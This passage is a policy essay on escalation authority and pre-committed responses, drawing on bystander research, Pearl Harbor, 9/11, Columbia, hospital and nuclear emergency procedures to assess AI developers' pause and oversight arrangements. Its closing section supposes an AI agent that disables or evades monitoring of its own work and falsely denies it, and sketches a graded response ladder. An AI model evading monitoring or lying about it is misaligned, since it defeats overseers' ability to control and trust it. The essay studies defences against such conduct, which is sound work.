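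### Bystanders and blame

The best-known evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. Each participant, a student at New York University, sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out whether anyone else had responded.

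| People the student believed could hear, including the student | Went for help before the seizure ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups in the first and last rows had only 13 students each. The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. When the experimenter came in, many were trembling and asked whether the victim was all right.

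If people in real groups acted independently at these rates, the chance that at least one would go for help in time would be 85 percent with one bystander, 86 percent with two and 84 percent with five, so adding bystanders would make almost no difference. Similarly, an AI company that sends an alert to five reviewers instead of one could be no more likely to have someone act on it.

Later research supports a weaker version of the effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), a meta-analysis by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of other bystanders reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and by less when the emergency was dangerous or the bystanders knew one another.

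For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them, and someone was more likely to step in when more people were present. In an earlier study of 764 bystanders to 81 violent incidents in Copenhagen, Liebst and colleagues found that each individual was less likely to intervene as the number of bystanders rose. Both results can be true because a larger crowd has more people who might intervene, so the chance that at least one of them does can rise even as each person's chance falls.

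The camera studies may overstate how often people would step in at an office, because an odd test result is harder to recognise as a problem than a street fight. But colleagues know one another, which should weaken the bystander effect.

Employees also have to think about blame. A leader who acts on a warning that turns out to be wrong faces visible, personal consequences, while one who ignores a correct warning shares the blame with predecessors and peers, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief by a former US intelligence officer who now runs corporate intelligence at a large company.

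A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *K* be the cost to an employee of raising a false alarm, *B* the total blame for a miss, *n* the number of people who would share that blame equally, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Raising the alarm costs the employee (1 − *p*)*K* on average, and staying silent costs *pB*/*n*. Someone who cared only about blame would speak up when

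*p* > *nK* / (*nK* + *B*)

Suppose the blame for a missed danger is 20 times as large as the penalty for a false alarm. An employee who would take all the blame should speak up when the danger is more than about 5 percent likely. If five people share the blame equally, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and with ten it rises to 33 percent. The company could bring the five-person threshold back to about 5 percent by making one person responsible, or by cutting the penalty for a false alarm by four fifths. Most people care about more than blame, but this model suggests the company should do both.

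### Pearl Harbor, September 11 and Columbia

Pearl Harbor was unprepared for the attack largely because neither of the two commanders there knew what the other was doing. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the US fleet, and General Walter Short commanded the Army's forces on Hawaii, including its radar. In 1946, the congressional committee that reported on the attack found that each man had assumed the other was doing more than he was. Short thought the Navy was flying long-range patrols. Kimmel thought the Army was on full alert, but Short had ordered precautions only against sabotage.

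Secrecy made this worse. According to Copple, both commanders had orders to share the Navy's war warning of November 27, 1941, with as few people as possible, and the warning never reached the Army's intelligence section in Hawaii. Kimmel also did not tell Short that Japanese diplomats had been ordered to destroy their codes, an order that often means a country expects to abandon its embassies within days.

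On the morning of December 7, the Army and the Navy each had a warning that the other lacked. Shortly before 7 a.m., the destroyer *Ward* reported that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. Kimmel was still waiting for confirmation when the air raid began. At 7:02, two Army privates at a radar station picked up a very large group of aircraft more than 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the Army's information centre. The duty officer, Kermit Tyler, was an Army fighter pilot on his second shift there, though Copple calls him a Navy lieutenant. American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning, so Tyler told the privates not to worry. The attack on the harbour began 53 minutes after the radar contact.

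Tyler's explanation was reasonable given what he knew. A Navy court of inquiry found that he had little training, no supervision and no staff. An officer who had also heard about the submarine would have found the harmless explanation harder to accept, but nobody had the job of putting the two reports together.

Diffusion of responsibility was more obvious in Washington. When the War Department warned Short in November, he replied that he had alerted his forces to prevent sabotage. Several senior officers could have noticed that this was an inadequate response to a threat of war, but none questioned it. The head of war planning assumed that Short was answering a different message. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, later accepted that this had been his opportunity to intervene.

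In the summer of 2001, many US agencies had warnings of an al-Qaeda attack. An FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about people of interest at Arizona flight schools. CIA officers knew that two al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country. In August, FBI agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. The 9/11 Commission (2004) concluded that "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case" and able to collect intelligence from across the government, assign tasks and report obstacles to someone who could remove them.

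Telling more people did not fix this. On July 5, White House staff briefed officials from domestic agencies, including the aviation and immigration authorities. Some attendees told the Commission they understood that they could brief their superiors but not send advisories to the field. A White House official remembered asking them to take the information home and "do what you can" with it. In late August, the FBI's New York office gave the search for one of the two operatives to an agent who had never had a counterterrorism lead. Headquarters had marked the request as routine, so he had 30 days to open the case, and the attacks came about two weeks later.

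In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. NASA engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but they lacked the authority to make that happen. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced three separate requests for images, none of which produced any. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, looked for a formal requirement for the images, found none, and stopped the effort to get military help. Some of the engineers had made their request through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers did not treat it as official.

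One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke apart on February 1 as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts.

The Board wrote that the engineers found themselves "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", much as Thiokol's engineers had before Challenger. They needed evidence of serious damage to justify asking for photographs, but only photographs could provide that evidence. The photographs might not have saved the crew, although the Board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been challenging but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough. Asking for photographs would have taken very little effort by comparison.

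### What hospitals learned about calling for help

Hospitals have tested remedies for these faults more thoroughly than most organisations. A patient's condition often worsens for hours before a cardiac arrest, while junior staff notice the signs and hesitate to disturb a senior doctor. Under a rapid response system, any nurse can call an emergency team when a patient meets fixed criteria, and the team must come. The criteria in one large trial included a pulse below 40 or above 140 and a systolic blood pressure below 90. Staff who were seriously worried could also call, even if every measurement was normal.

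That trial, known as MERIT, randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce the system and left the other 11 as they were. *Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System* (Hillman and colleagues, 2005) reports that over six months, staff in the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without them, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

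One likely reason is that staff often didn't call the team for patients who had met the criteria. Outcomes also improved in the comparison hospitals during the study, and six months may be too short to change how a ward works. A later review by Maharaj and colleagues, *Rapid Response Systems* (2015), associated these systems with about a third fewer cardiac arrests in adults and 13 percent fewer deaths in hospital. Most of the studies it covered compared hospitals before and after they introduced a system, so other improvements in care may account for some of the benefit.

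Staff may not call for help even when they have a clear rule and the authority to do so. *What Stops Hospital Clinical Staff from Following Protocols?* (Shearer et al., 2012) found that in an Australian health service, about four in ten patients who met the criteria for a call did not get the required response. Most of the staff involved had recognised that the patient met the criteria, and most were quite or very concerned. They had the information they needed, but something about the ward, such as a wish to handle the problem locally or a fear of criticism, discouraged them from using their authority to call.

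England has since extended the right to call to patients and their families. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after her parents raised concerns about her care in a London hospital. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Martha's Rule gives patients, relatives and staff a way to ask for an urgent review by a different team. According to NHS England, people made 4,906 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, and 241 of them, about one in twenty, led to potentially life-saving interventions.

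These figures have no comparison group, and some of the 241 patients would have received the same treatment anyway. Even so, at one in twenty, the calls look worthwhile under the cost-loss rule, since a wasted review takes only a little of a clinician's time. Families also have an advantage over staff because they have no manager at the hospital to offend.

### Who can stop an AI developer

Most AI developers have not said clearly who can stop a model. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve published frameworks and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. This should be one of the easier gaps to close, since other industries already have such officers. A developer that adopted its peers' best governance practices would score 75 percent on governance,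 compared with a median of 20 percent.

Anthropic's arrangement is the most explicit. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of its risks is adequate and whether its plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members. The board and the Trust must approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic still listed this version as current on December 2, 2026.

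If both signatures are necessary, either person can stop a release by refusing to sign, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement. It also doesn't limit the chief executive's power to replace the officer. Because the officer could lose the job for refusing, the officer has less authority than the policy appears to give.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has shown that he can slow the company down when he wants to. In November 2026 he announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, and Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. These statements are reassuring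 only when the chief executive is worried, and the harder case is when the officer wants to stop and the chief executive does not.

Anthropic's employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients include a board member. The company promises to investigate, to update the board every quarter and to protect staff from retaliation. However, AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that this process covers only breaches of the scaling policy. An employee who believes that a decision was dangerous but followed the policy has no breach to report. Such cases may have become more common since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and made many of its safety plans public goals instead of firm commitments.

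Staff also need to know enough to object. Anthropic gives complete copies of its risk reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, its policy required it to give complete copies to everyone with regular clearance, who now get a redacted version. Anthropic says this is because the information is sensitive, which may be a good reason and is the same one the services gave in Hawaii. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They may notice problems that staff have come to accept, but their access does not give them the power to stop anything.

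Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

The same announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes something close to a hospital's rapid response system. If automated monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a tool the company has built to carry out a pause. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops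 output if the tool itself fails.

This is a good design in most respects. Doubt leads to a pause, so the staff who want to continue have the burden of proof, unlike at NASA. The weak point is that OpenAI pages three teams and says "those teams" should pause the activity, but does not say who gives the order if they disagree or if each waits for the others. People also account for nearly all the delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring flags something, and the teams then have another 30, so an agent could keep working for about an hour before the 35 seconds begin. Putting one person on each shift in charge of the pause would require almost no extra resources.

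The announcement covers alerts from machines but does not describe a way for a worried employee to page the same teams. In the hospital system, pages from worried staff catch problems that the monitors miss.

Other developers give less detail. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned the review of response plans to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, not to a named officer. Elon Musk's company xAI wrote in August 2025 that it intended to designate an owner responsible for reducing each major risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. That responsibility is useful, but it doesn't by itself give the owner authority to hold back a model.

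Formal authority can also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The episode suggests that a board will struggle to enforce a decision if the staff, investors and customers who stand to lose from it have not accepted the board's authority beforehand. OpenAI's board had not acted on a safety trigger, so the episode provides little evidence about whether its judgment was right.

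Recent changes at OpenAI have made its internal checks harder to assess. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. That could help, because someone who runs research can order a pause and expect people to obey. But the same person would also be responsible for the research that the pause delayed. The Financial Times reported that the company had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

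In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees who said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The three also warned that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Twenty House Democrats then wrote to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on model development until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

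OpenAI's account may be correct, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. But if other employees think the three lost their jobs for speaking up, even if they are wrong, *K* has risen in the model above, and they will wait for stronger evidence before they say anything. An independent review of any dismissal that follows a safety complaint would help an innocent company as well as a wronged employee.

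### Easterly's weekly council

A government could face the same problem across several companies. Jen Easterly led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025 and worked in counterterrorism before that. In her August 2026 Oman Observer article, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, she compares recent AI incidents with the warnings of 2001. She proposes that the federal government convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials.

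The council would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models. It would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence was, and what the government should do now if that explanation were true. After each meeting, it would send a classified assessment with the evidence on both sides to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next. That official could order further government testing, convene an emergency response or brief the president on the gravest risks.

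The proposal would handle divided knowledge well. One company may see an odd behaviour once and dismiss it, while a council that hears of the same behaviour from three companies can recognise a pattern. The agency Easterly used to head ran a similar partnership on cyberdefence. She reports that fierce competitors shared sensitive information there, although she calls it imperfect and hard, and her former role means she is not a neutral judge of how well it worked.

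The official's authority is the weaker part. Easterly says that the council would need no new agency or statute, which would make it quick to set up. But none of the powers she lists would let the official stop a training run or a release. The United States already had a White House coordinator for counterterrorism in 2001, Richard Clarke, who chaired frequent meetings between agencies and could press them to act, but did not command them. An AI official with a similar role could learn of a danger and still be asking a company to respond days later.

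The council would also depend on the companies to report their own problems in front of their competitors. If its members imagine the worst plausible explanation every week, the official will soon have many alarming scenarios that came to nothing. Betts warned about this use of worst-case analysis. Easterly asks for evidence against each scenario, which should help, but she doesn't say how strong a scenario must be before the official must act.

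The council would be worth trying, because the meetings would take few resources and no other body in her account would compare incidents across companies. It would work better if the official had to publish or record a decision within days of certain findings, such as the same serious behaviour in models from two developers. A weekly meeting is too slow to respond to an agent attacking a computer system, so each company would still need its own arrangements for the first hour.

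### An escalation rule

Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more authority, by a set route and within a set time. The person who receives it needs escalation authority, which is the power to order a response without first winning the agreement of those it will cost. A developer could adopt a rule like this one, in which the times are only examples:

1. Every trigger has one named owner and one named deputy. One of them is always on duty, and all staff can see which. The person on duty can order the first response alone.
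2. The owner records a decision and the reasons for it by a deadline. This is 30 minutes for a possible security breach in progress and two working days for an ambiguous test result.
3. If the deadline passes without a written decision, the first response begins. It continues until someone with the authority to end it does so in writing.
4. Anyone who thinks that the owner or a manager is mishandling a warning can take it directly to a designated board member, without asking permission. The board member can also order the first response.
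5. Nobody loses pay, promotion or employment for raising a false alarm in good faith. Someone outside the owner's department reviews any later dismissal of a person who raised one.

The deadline and the default matter most when nobody wants to decide. At NASA, the requests for images could lapse because silence had the same effect as a refusal. Under this rule, Ham would have had to write down why NASA should not request the images, and if she had written nothing, NASA would have requested them. The fourth part would have let Rocha send his email without jumping the chain of command, because the second route would have been part of that chain.

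The owner also needs to see all the reports. A duty officer who sees only one monitor's alerts is in Tyler's position, no matter how much authority they have. The anomaly log should therefore go to the owner, along with related warnings from the security team and outside researchers.

Protecting people who raise false alarms is probably the hardest part of the rule to put into practice, though it is the easiest to write. The Cipher Brief article calls it a cultural problem and says that senior leaders have to defend subordinates who acted prudently on a warning that came to nothing. A company can at least look for signs of failure by comparing the anomalies that met a trigger with the calls that staff made, as the hospital researchers did. If people called about only half of them, the company would know that staff often weren't following the rule. It could also run drills in which the correct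 response is to call, and thank people publicly when a real call turns out to be a false alarm.

An automatic default is acceptable only if the first response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Pausing one agent's work for a few hours usually meets both conditions. Decisions to delete a model or contact the police should wait for a person, because those actions are hard to undo.

### When the person in charge is wrong

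Giving one person this much power has dangers. The owner may misjudge the evidence, as Tyler did, or may come to share the outlook of the people who want the release. An owner with valuable shares in the company has a financial reason to let the release proceed. An owner who distrusts the whole project might repeatedly stop harmless work.

Going back to committees would reduce any one person's influence, but committees can fail too. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated the Tumbler Ridge account, and the company did not call the police. Making it easier to stop than to restart would work better. If either the owner or the board member can order a pause, but both must agree to end it, a danger gets through only when both miss it.

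Letting either of two people order a pause means fewer misses but more false alarms, as with running two tests and responding when either one fires. The extra false alarms are tolerable if the pause is short but could be ruinous if it is long. The reduction in misses disappears if the two people are not really independent, for instance because the same chief executive chose them both and sets their pay.

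Capture is harder to prevent than error, because a captured owner may be competent and sincere. The board, not the chief executive, should appoint the owner and approve any dismissal, and the owner's bonus should not depend on release dates. Fixed terms would help too, although a company would lose some expertise each time it replaced the owner.

Naming an owner can also make everyone else less watchful. An engineer who knows that someone else is responsible for stopping a dangerous model may assume that person has already seen the problem. The rule therefore gives one person the duty to decide but requires everyone to report problems.

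Written decisions let other people correct the owner. A board member who reads a year of them can see whether the owner has ever decided to stop, whether the reasons have become shorter, and how often the owner turned out to be wrong. The board should read the decisions to continue as carefully as the decisions to stop, because someone will usually complain about a pause, while a mistaken decision to continue may go unnoticed until the harm occurs.

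## Committing in advance to graded and reversible responses

An owner with full authority to act on a warning still needs a response to order. If nobody has prepared one, the person who receives an ambiguous warning has to judge the evidence and invent a remedy at the same time. Asking for more study postpones both jobs. A study costs little and can start the same day, and people rarely get into trouble for wanting better data. A remedy improvised in a meeting has no budget or end date, so it can look worse than the danger.

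The two jobs also interfere with each other, because people who dislike the remedy tend to attack the evidence. On the night before Challenger's launch, the only remedy under discussion was a temperature limit that might have grounded the shuttle until April, and NASA's managers attacked the engineers' data. If NASA had already had a procedure for waiting a day or two in unusual cold, the engineers would have had to prove much less with the same data.

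A pre-committed response is an action that people choose, fund and authorise before the evidence arrives. When it arrives, they only have to decide whether it meets the condition for acting.

### Famine warnings and flood money

From August 2010, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a UN food-security unit warned repeatedly that drought was pushing Somalia towards a food crisis. Most of the extra aid came only after the UN declared a famine on July 20, 2011. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in 2013 that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, more than half of them children under five.

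The forecasts were good, but they didn't oblige anyone to release money. Rob Bailey argued in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a 2012 report for the think tank Chatham House, that governments saw political risk in paying for a crisis that might not happen and little reward for preventing one. The armed group al-Shabaab, which controlled much of the south, also restricted aid agencies, and US counterterrorism rules made agencies afraid to work there.

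Aid agencies have since tried attaching funds to the forecast itself, which they call anticipatory action. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, evaluated one of the largest trials, along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. The UN's emergency fund had set the money aside, and the World Food Programme (WFP) had agreed on the payments and two triggers:

1. The first trigger fired on July 4, when forecasts gave a better than even chance of a one-in-five-year flood about ten days later. WFP began telephoning households on existing aid lists to check their names and payment accounts.
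2. The second fired on July 11, when the five-day forecast put the river more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. This committed WFP to sending the money.

Payments began on July 14. WFP sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to 23,434 households, on average seven days before the flood peaked in their area. In 2019, similar payments arrived about 100 days after the peak. If the second trigger had never fired, WFP would have lost little more than the cost of the phone calls.

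| Outcome | Households without the cash | Households sent the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a full day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate three meals the previous day, about three months later | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction out of ten, about three months later | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The trial was not randomised. The comparison households were on the same lists but had no working account with bKash, the only payment company WFP used. They had slightly less schooling, and people who keep an account active may differ in other ways that the surveys missed. The figures for going without food come from a smaller survey in December, when people had to recall what they had eaten in July. By then the two groups no longer differed in children's meals or life satisfaction, though adults in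 the households sent cash were eating better.

A more important limit is that the study compares early cash with no cash, when the usual alternative is late cash. Pople and colleagues say they cannot compare early cash with late cash. The case for paying early is partly that families would otherwise have waited three months, and partly that money arriving in October comes too late to help them move livestock in July.

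WFP had also left a gap in its preparation by contracting only one of 16 payment companies. It had aimed to reach 40,000 households, but more than 16,000 got nothing, many of them for this reason. Still, giving money was a clever choice, because even if the flood hadn't come, it would have gone to very poor families, who would mostly have spent it on food. A response that does some good even after a false alarm needs much less evidence to justify it.

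### Nuclear plants and the clock

US nuclear plants must follow responses set in advance as a condition of their licences. Each reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set minimum performance levels for important equipment, called limiting conditions for operation (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). When a reactor fails to meet one, federal regulations require the operator to shut it down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit (eCFR).

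The remedies come with time limits. NRC's *Certificate of Compliance No. 1014 Appendix A*, a document from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, gives a simplified example:

| Condition | Required action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A. One system is outside its limit | Restore the system | 7 days |
| B. Nobody has completed action A in time | Complete actions B.1 and B.2 | 12 hours for B.1 and 36 hours for B.2, both counted from the start of condition B |

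Reactor specifications use the same structure as that certificate, which is not itself a reactor licence. When no other rule covers a situation, one plant's specifications, also published by the NRC, default to hot shutdown within eight hours and cold shutdown within the next 30 hours.

Operators can spend the seven days repairing the system or studying it, but studying it does not extend the deadline. The NRC normally lets them stop the required actions once they meet the original condition again. Worse problems require a stricter response. Lochbaum writes that a reactor that exceeds a safety limit, such as one protecting the barriers around its fuel, must shut down and cannot restart without formal permission from the NRC.

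A second system covers emergencies. Each plant has emergency action levels, which the NRC defines as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for declaring one of four classes of emergency. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), writes guidance on setting them. The table shows how NEI (2012) treats one kind of trigger, a release of radioactive material.

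| Class | Radiation trigger | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | A release above twice the plant's limits for an hour | Plant staff get ready |
| Alert | An offsite dose above 10 millirem | Emergency staff stand by, and local authorities get updates |
| Site Area Emergency | Above 100 millirem | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff go to their posts |
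| General Emergency | Above 1,000 millirem | Local authorities start planned measures to protect the public |

The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources, so the first two emergency classes trigger a response at doses that would harm almost nobody. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* page calls this a graded response.

Operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show a trigger has been reached. They then have another 15 minutes to notify the state and county, and must tell the regulator within an hour of the declaration. According to the NRC, the authorities they notify already have the power to take planned action. NEI warns that the first 15 minutes are not a "grace period" to fix the problem and avoid a declaration. If nobody knows when a release began, the operator must assume it has already lasted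 long enough to meet the trigger.

The guidance leaves room for judgement, mostly in favour of acting. The person in charge can declare an emergency that fits none of the listed triggers, or declare one early because a trigger is about to be met. Staff must check that a reading is real, since an unnecessary evacuation can injure people, but they must do so quickly.

The association's revised guidance (NEI, 2024) dropped the hour-long release in the table's first row because plants could handle it without declaring an emergency. It also dropped a trigger that required staff to collect liquid samples outdoors and analyse them in a laboratory, because this could take hours and staff had to assess the trigger within 15 minutes. Anthropic's laboratory trial had the same weakness.

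The history of the O-rings is a reason to be somewhat suspicious when a trade association removes triggers. But this association's summary gives the old and new wording and the reason for each change, and the NRC has since added the revision to its list of acceptable guidance.

Setting deadlines doesn't guarantee that plants will meet them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness* lists plants that broke emergency planning rules even though the industry and its regulator had agreed on the guidance. No US plant has declared a General Emergency, the highest class, since Three Mile Island in 1979, so the evidence that this class would work comes from exercises.

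### The vaccine programme with no stopping rule

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people. The government suspended them in December, after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

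In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review of the programme for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg concluded that officials had decided more in March than they needed to. Manufacturers had to start then to have vaccine ready by autumn, but officials could have decided later whether to give it to anyone. Instead, they presented both steps to the president as one choice and planned no occasion to reconsider. Russell Alexander, one of their scientific advisers, had wanted to know what new evidence should move the country from storing the vaccine to using it. Officials never wrote down an answer, so the absence of swine flu through the southern hemisphere's winter did not count as a reason to wait.

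David Sencer, who ran the government's Center for Disease Control at the time, still defended the decision decades later. He argued that influenza can spread faster than a vaccination campaign, so doses in a warehouse might have come too late. This is a serious objection to stockpiling, but it doesn't explain why the plan had no stopping condition. For example, officials could have sent the vaccine to local clinics and started vaccinating as soon as a second outbreak appeared anywhere in the world.

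### Petrov's false alarm

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not detected anything. He later put his confidence at about 50-50. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

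Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and officers above him might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But a system that launched missiles automatically in response to such an alarm would have started a war that nobody could undo.

A sensible person should not always be free to overrule the alarm. Kermit Tyler, the duty officer at Pearl Harbor, also had a reasonable, harmless explanation for what his radar showed, and he was wrong. The cases differ in what a mistaken response would have done. A false alarm from Tyler would have needlessly called some pilots and gunners to duty on a Sunday morning. An irreversible response should wait for both a person's decision and evidence from a second, independent source, even if that takes some of the time available.

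### What AI developers promise to do

Early frontier safety frameworks contained some definite responses. As the Carnegie Endowment primer described them in 2024, OpenAI's first framework barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from developing one further if the risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind instead planned to choose its safeguards case by case. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which could mean only running more precise tests.

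The wider set of twelve frameworks is vaguer still. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 21 percent for its planned treatment of risks, and found that a developer adopting its peers' best practices would score 54 percent. Developers often commit to developing safeguards later instead of specifying them now. When the frameworks discuss the danger that people lose control of a model, they mostly describe open research questions. The scores cover only published documents, so a company may have better private plans.

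Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens if prevention fails. The paper credits developers with "firm pre-commitments to halt", but that no longer describes Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause.

Developers have a stronger case for keeping discretion over the later steps of a response than over the first ones. They don't know what the first serious incident will look like, and a detailed plan for the wrong emergency could waste the first day. But saving the logs, retesting the model and cutting off its access to sensitive systems would help in almost any emergency.

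China has a more developed general scheme for emergencies. Its emergency response law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose that regulators require frontier safety frameworks as part of this scheme. They place the core of a framework in the first two phases. For the response phase, they suggest that developers restrict or suspend dangerous models, that computing providers cut off hardware, and that outside experts, vetted in advance, help with repairs. These measures are sensible, but the proposal doesn't specify how quickly anyone must take them or when they should end.

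A voluntary Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI comes closer to a graded response. When a model approaches a "yellow line", developers should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a "red line" *can* lead to limits on development or release. Chinese regulators also gave a partial response in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through companies and local governments. They restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, where they worried about data security, but did not ban it everywhere.

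The deadlines in new laws are mainly for reporting. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's code of practice allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, California allows 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a 72-hour deadline. An official who receives such a report may still have to decide from scratch how to respond.

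Mengesha proposes a registry to fill this gap. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Every plan would specify a trigger, an action and the resources set aside for it. Somalia's forecasters had no such resources. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, and companies may resist revealing their plans to competitors, though the authority could keep the filings confidential.

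Some AI safety writers now argue for preparing specifically for ambiguous "warning shots", meaning failures that alarm people without ending in catastrophe. They think these have become more likely because developers replace models often and models are very good at some tasks and poor at others. A model might therefore attempt something harmful and fail. The public could then ignore the incident or demand rules that address the wrong problem. Critics worry that planning around such incidents will reward people who exaggerate weak signals. A modest first response, such as retesting the model, should reduce the temptation to exaggerate, because nobody would have to call the incident a catastrophe to trigger it.

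### A ladder for an agent that weakens its monitoring

Suppose a developer sets a tripwire for when an AI agent disables, weakens or evades the monitoring of its own work without explicit permission from a person. This is an ambiguous warning, because the agent may only have been removing an obstacle to its task. The ladder of responses below is one possibility, and all its numbers are invented.

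| Rung | Trigger | Owner | Time limit | Cost | Stand-down rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extra logging of all the model's agent work | One case, whatever the explanation | Duty owner | Starts within 30 minutes | $20,000 | Staff prove the cause and verify a fix |
| 2. Independent retest | No proven cause after two working days | Head of a test team outside the model's department | Result within 10 days | $200,000 | The behaviour does not recur in a set number of replays |
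| 3. Restricted access: no passwords, internet or control of monitoring tools | A second case, a false denial by the agent, a retest that reproduces the behaviour, or no result by the deadline | Duty owner | Starts within 4 hours; fix due in 21 days | $2 million a week | A fix passes the retest, and the duty owner and a board member sign |
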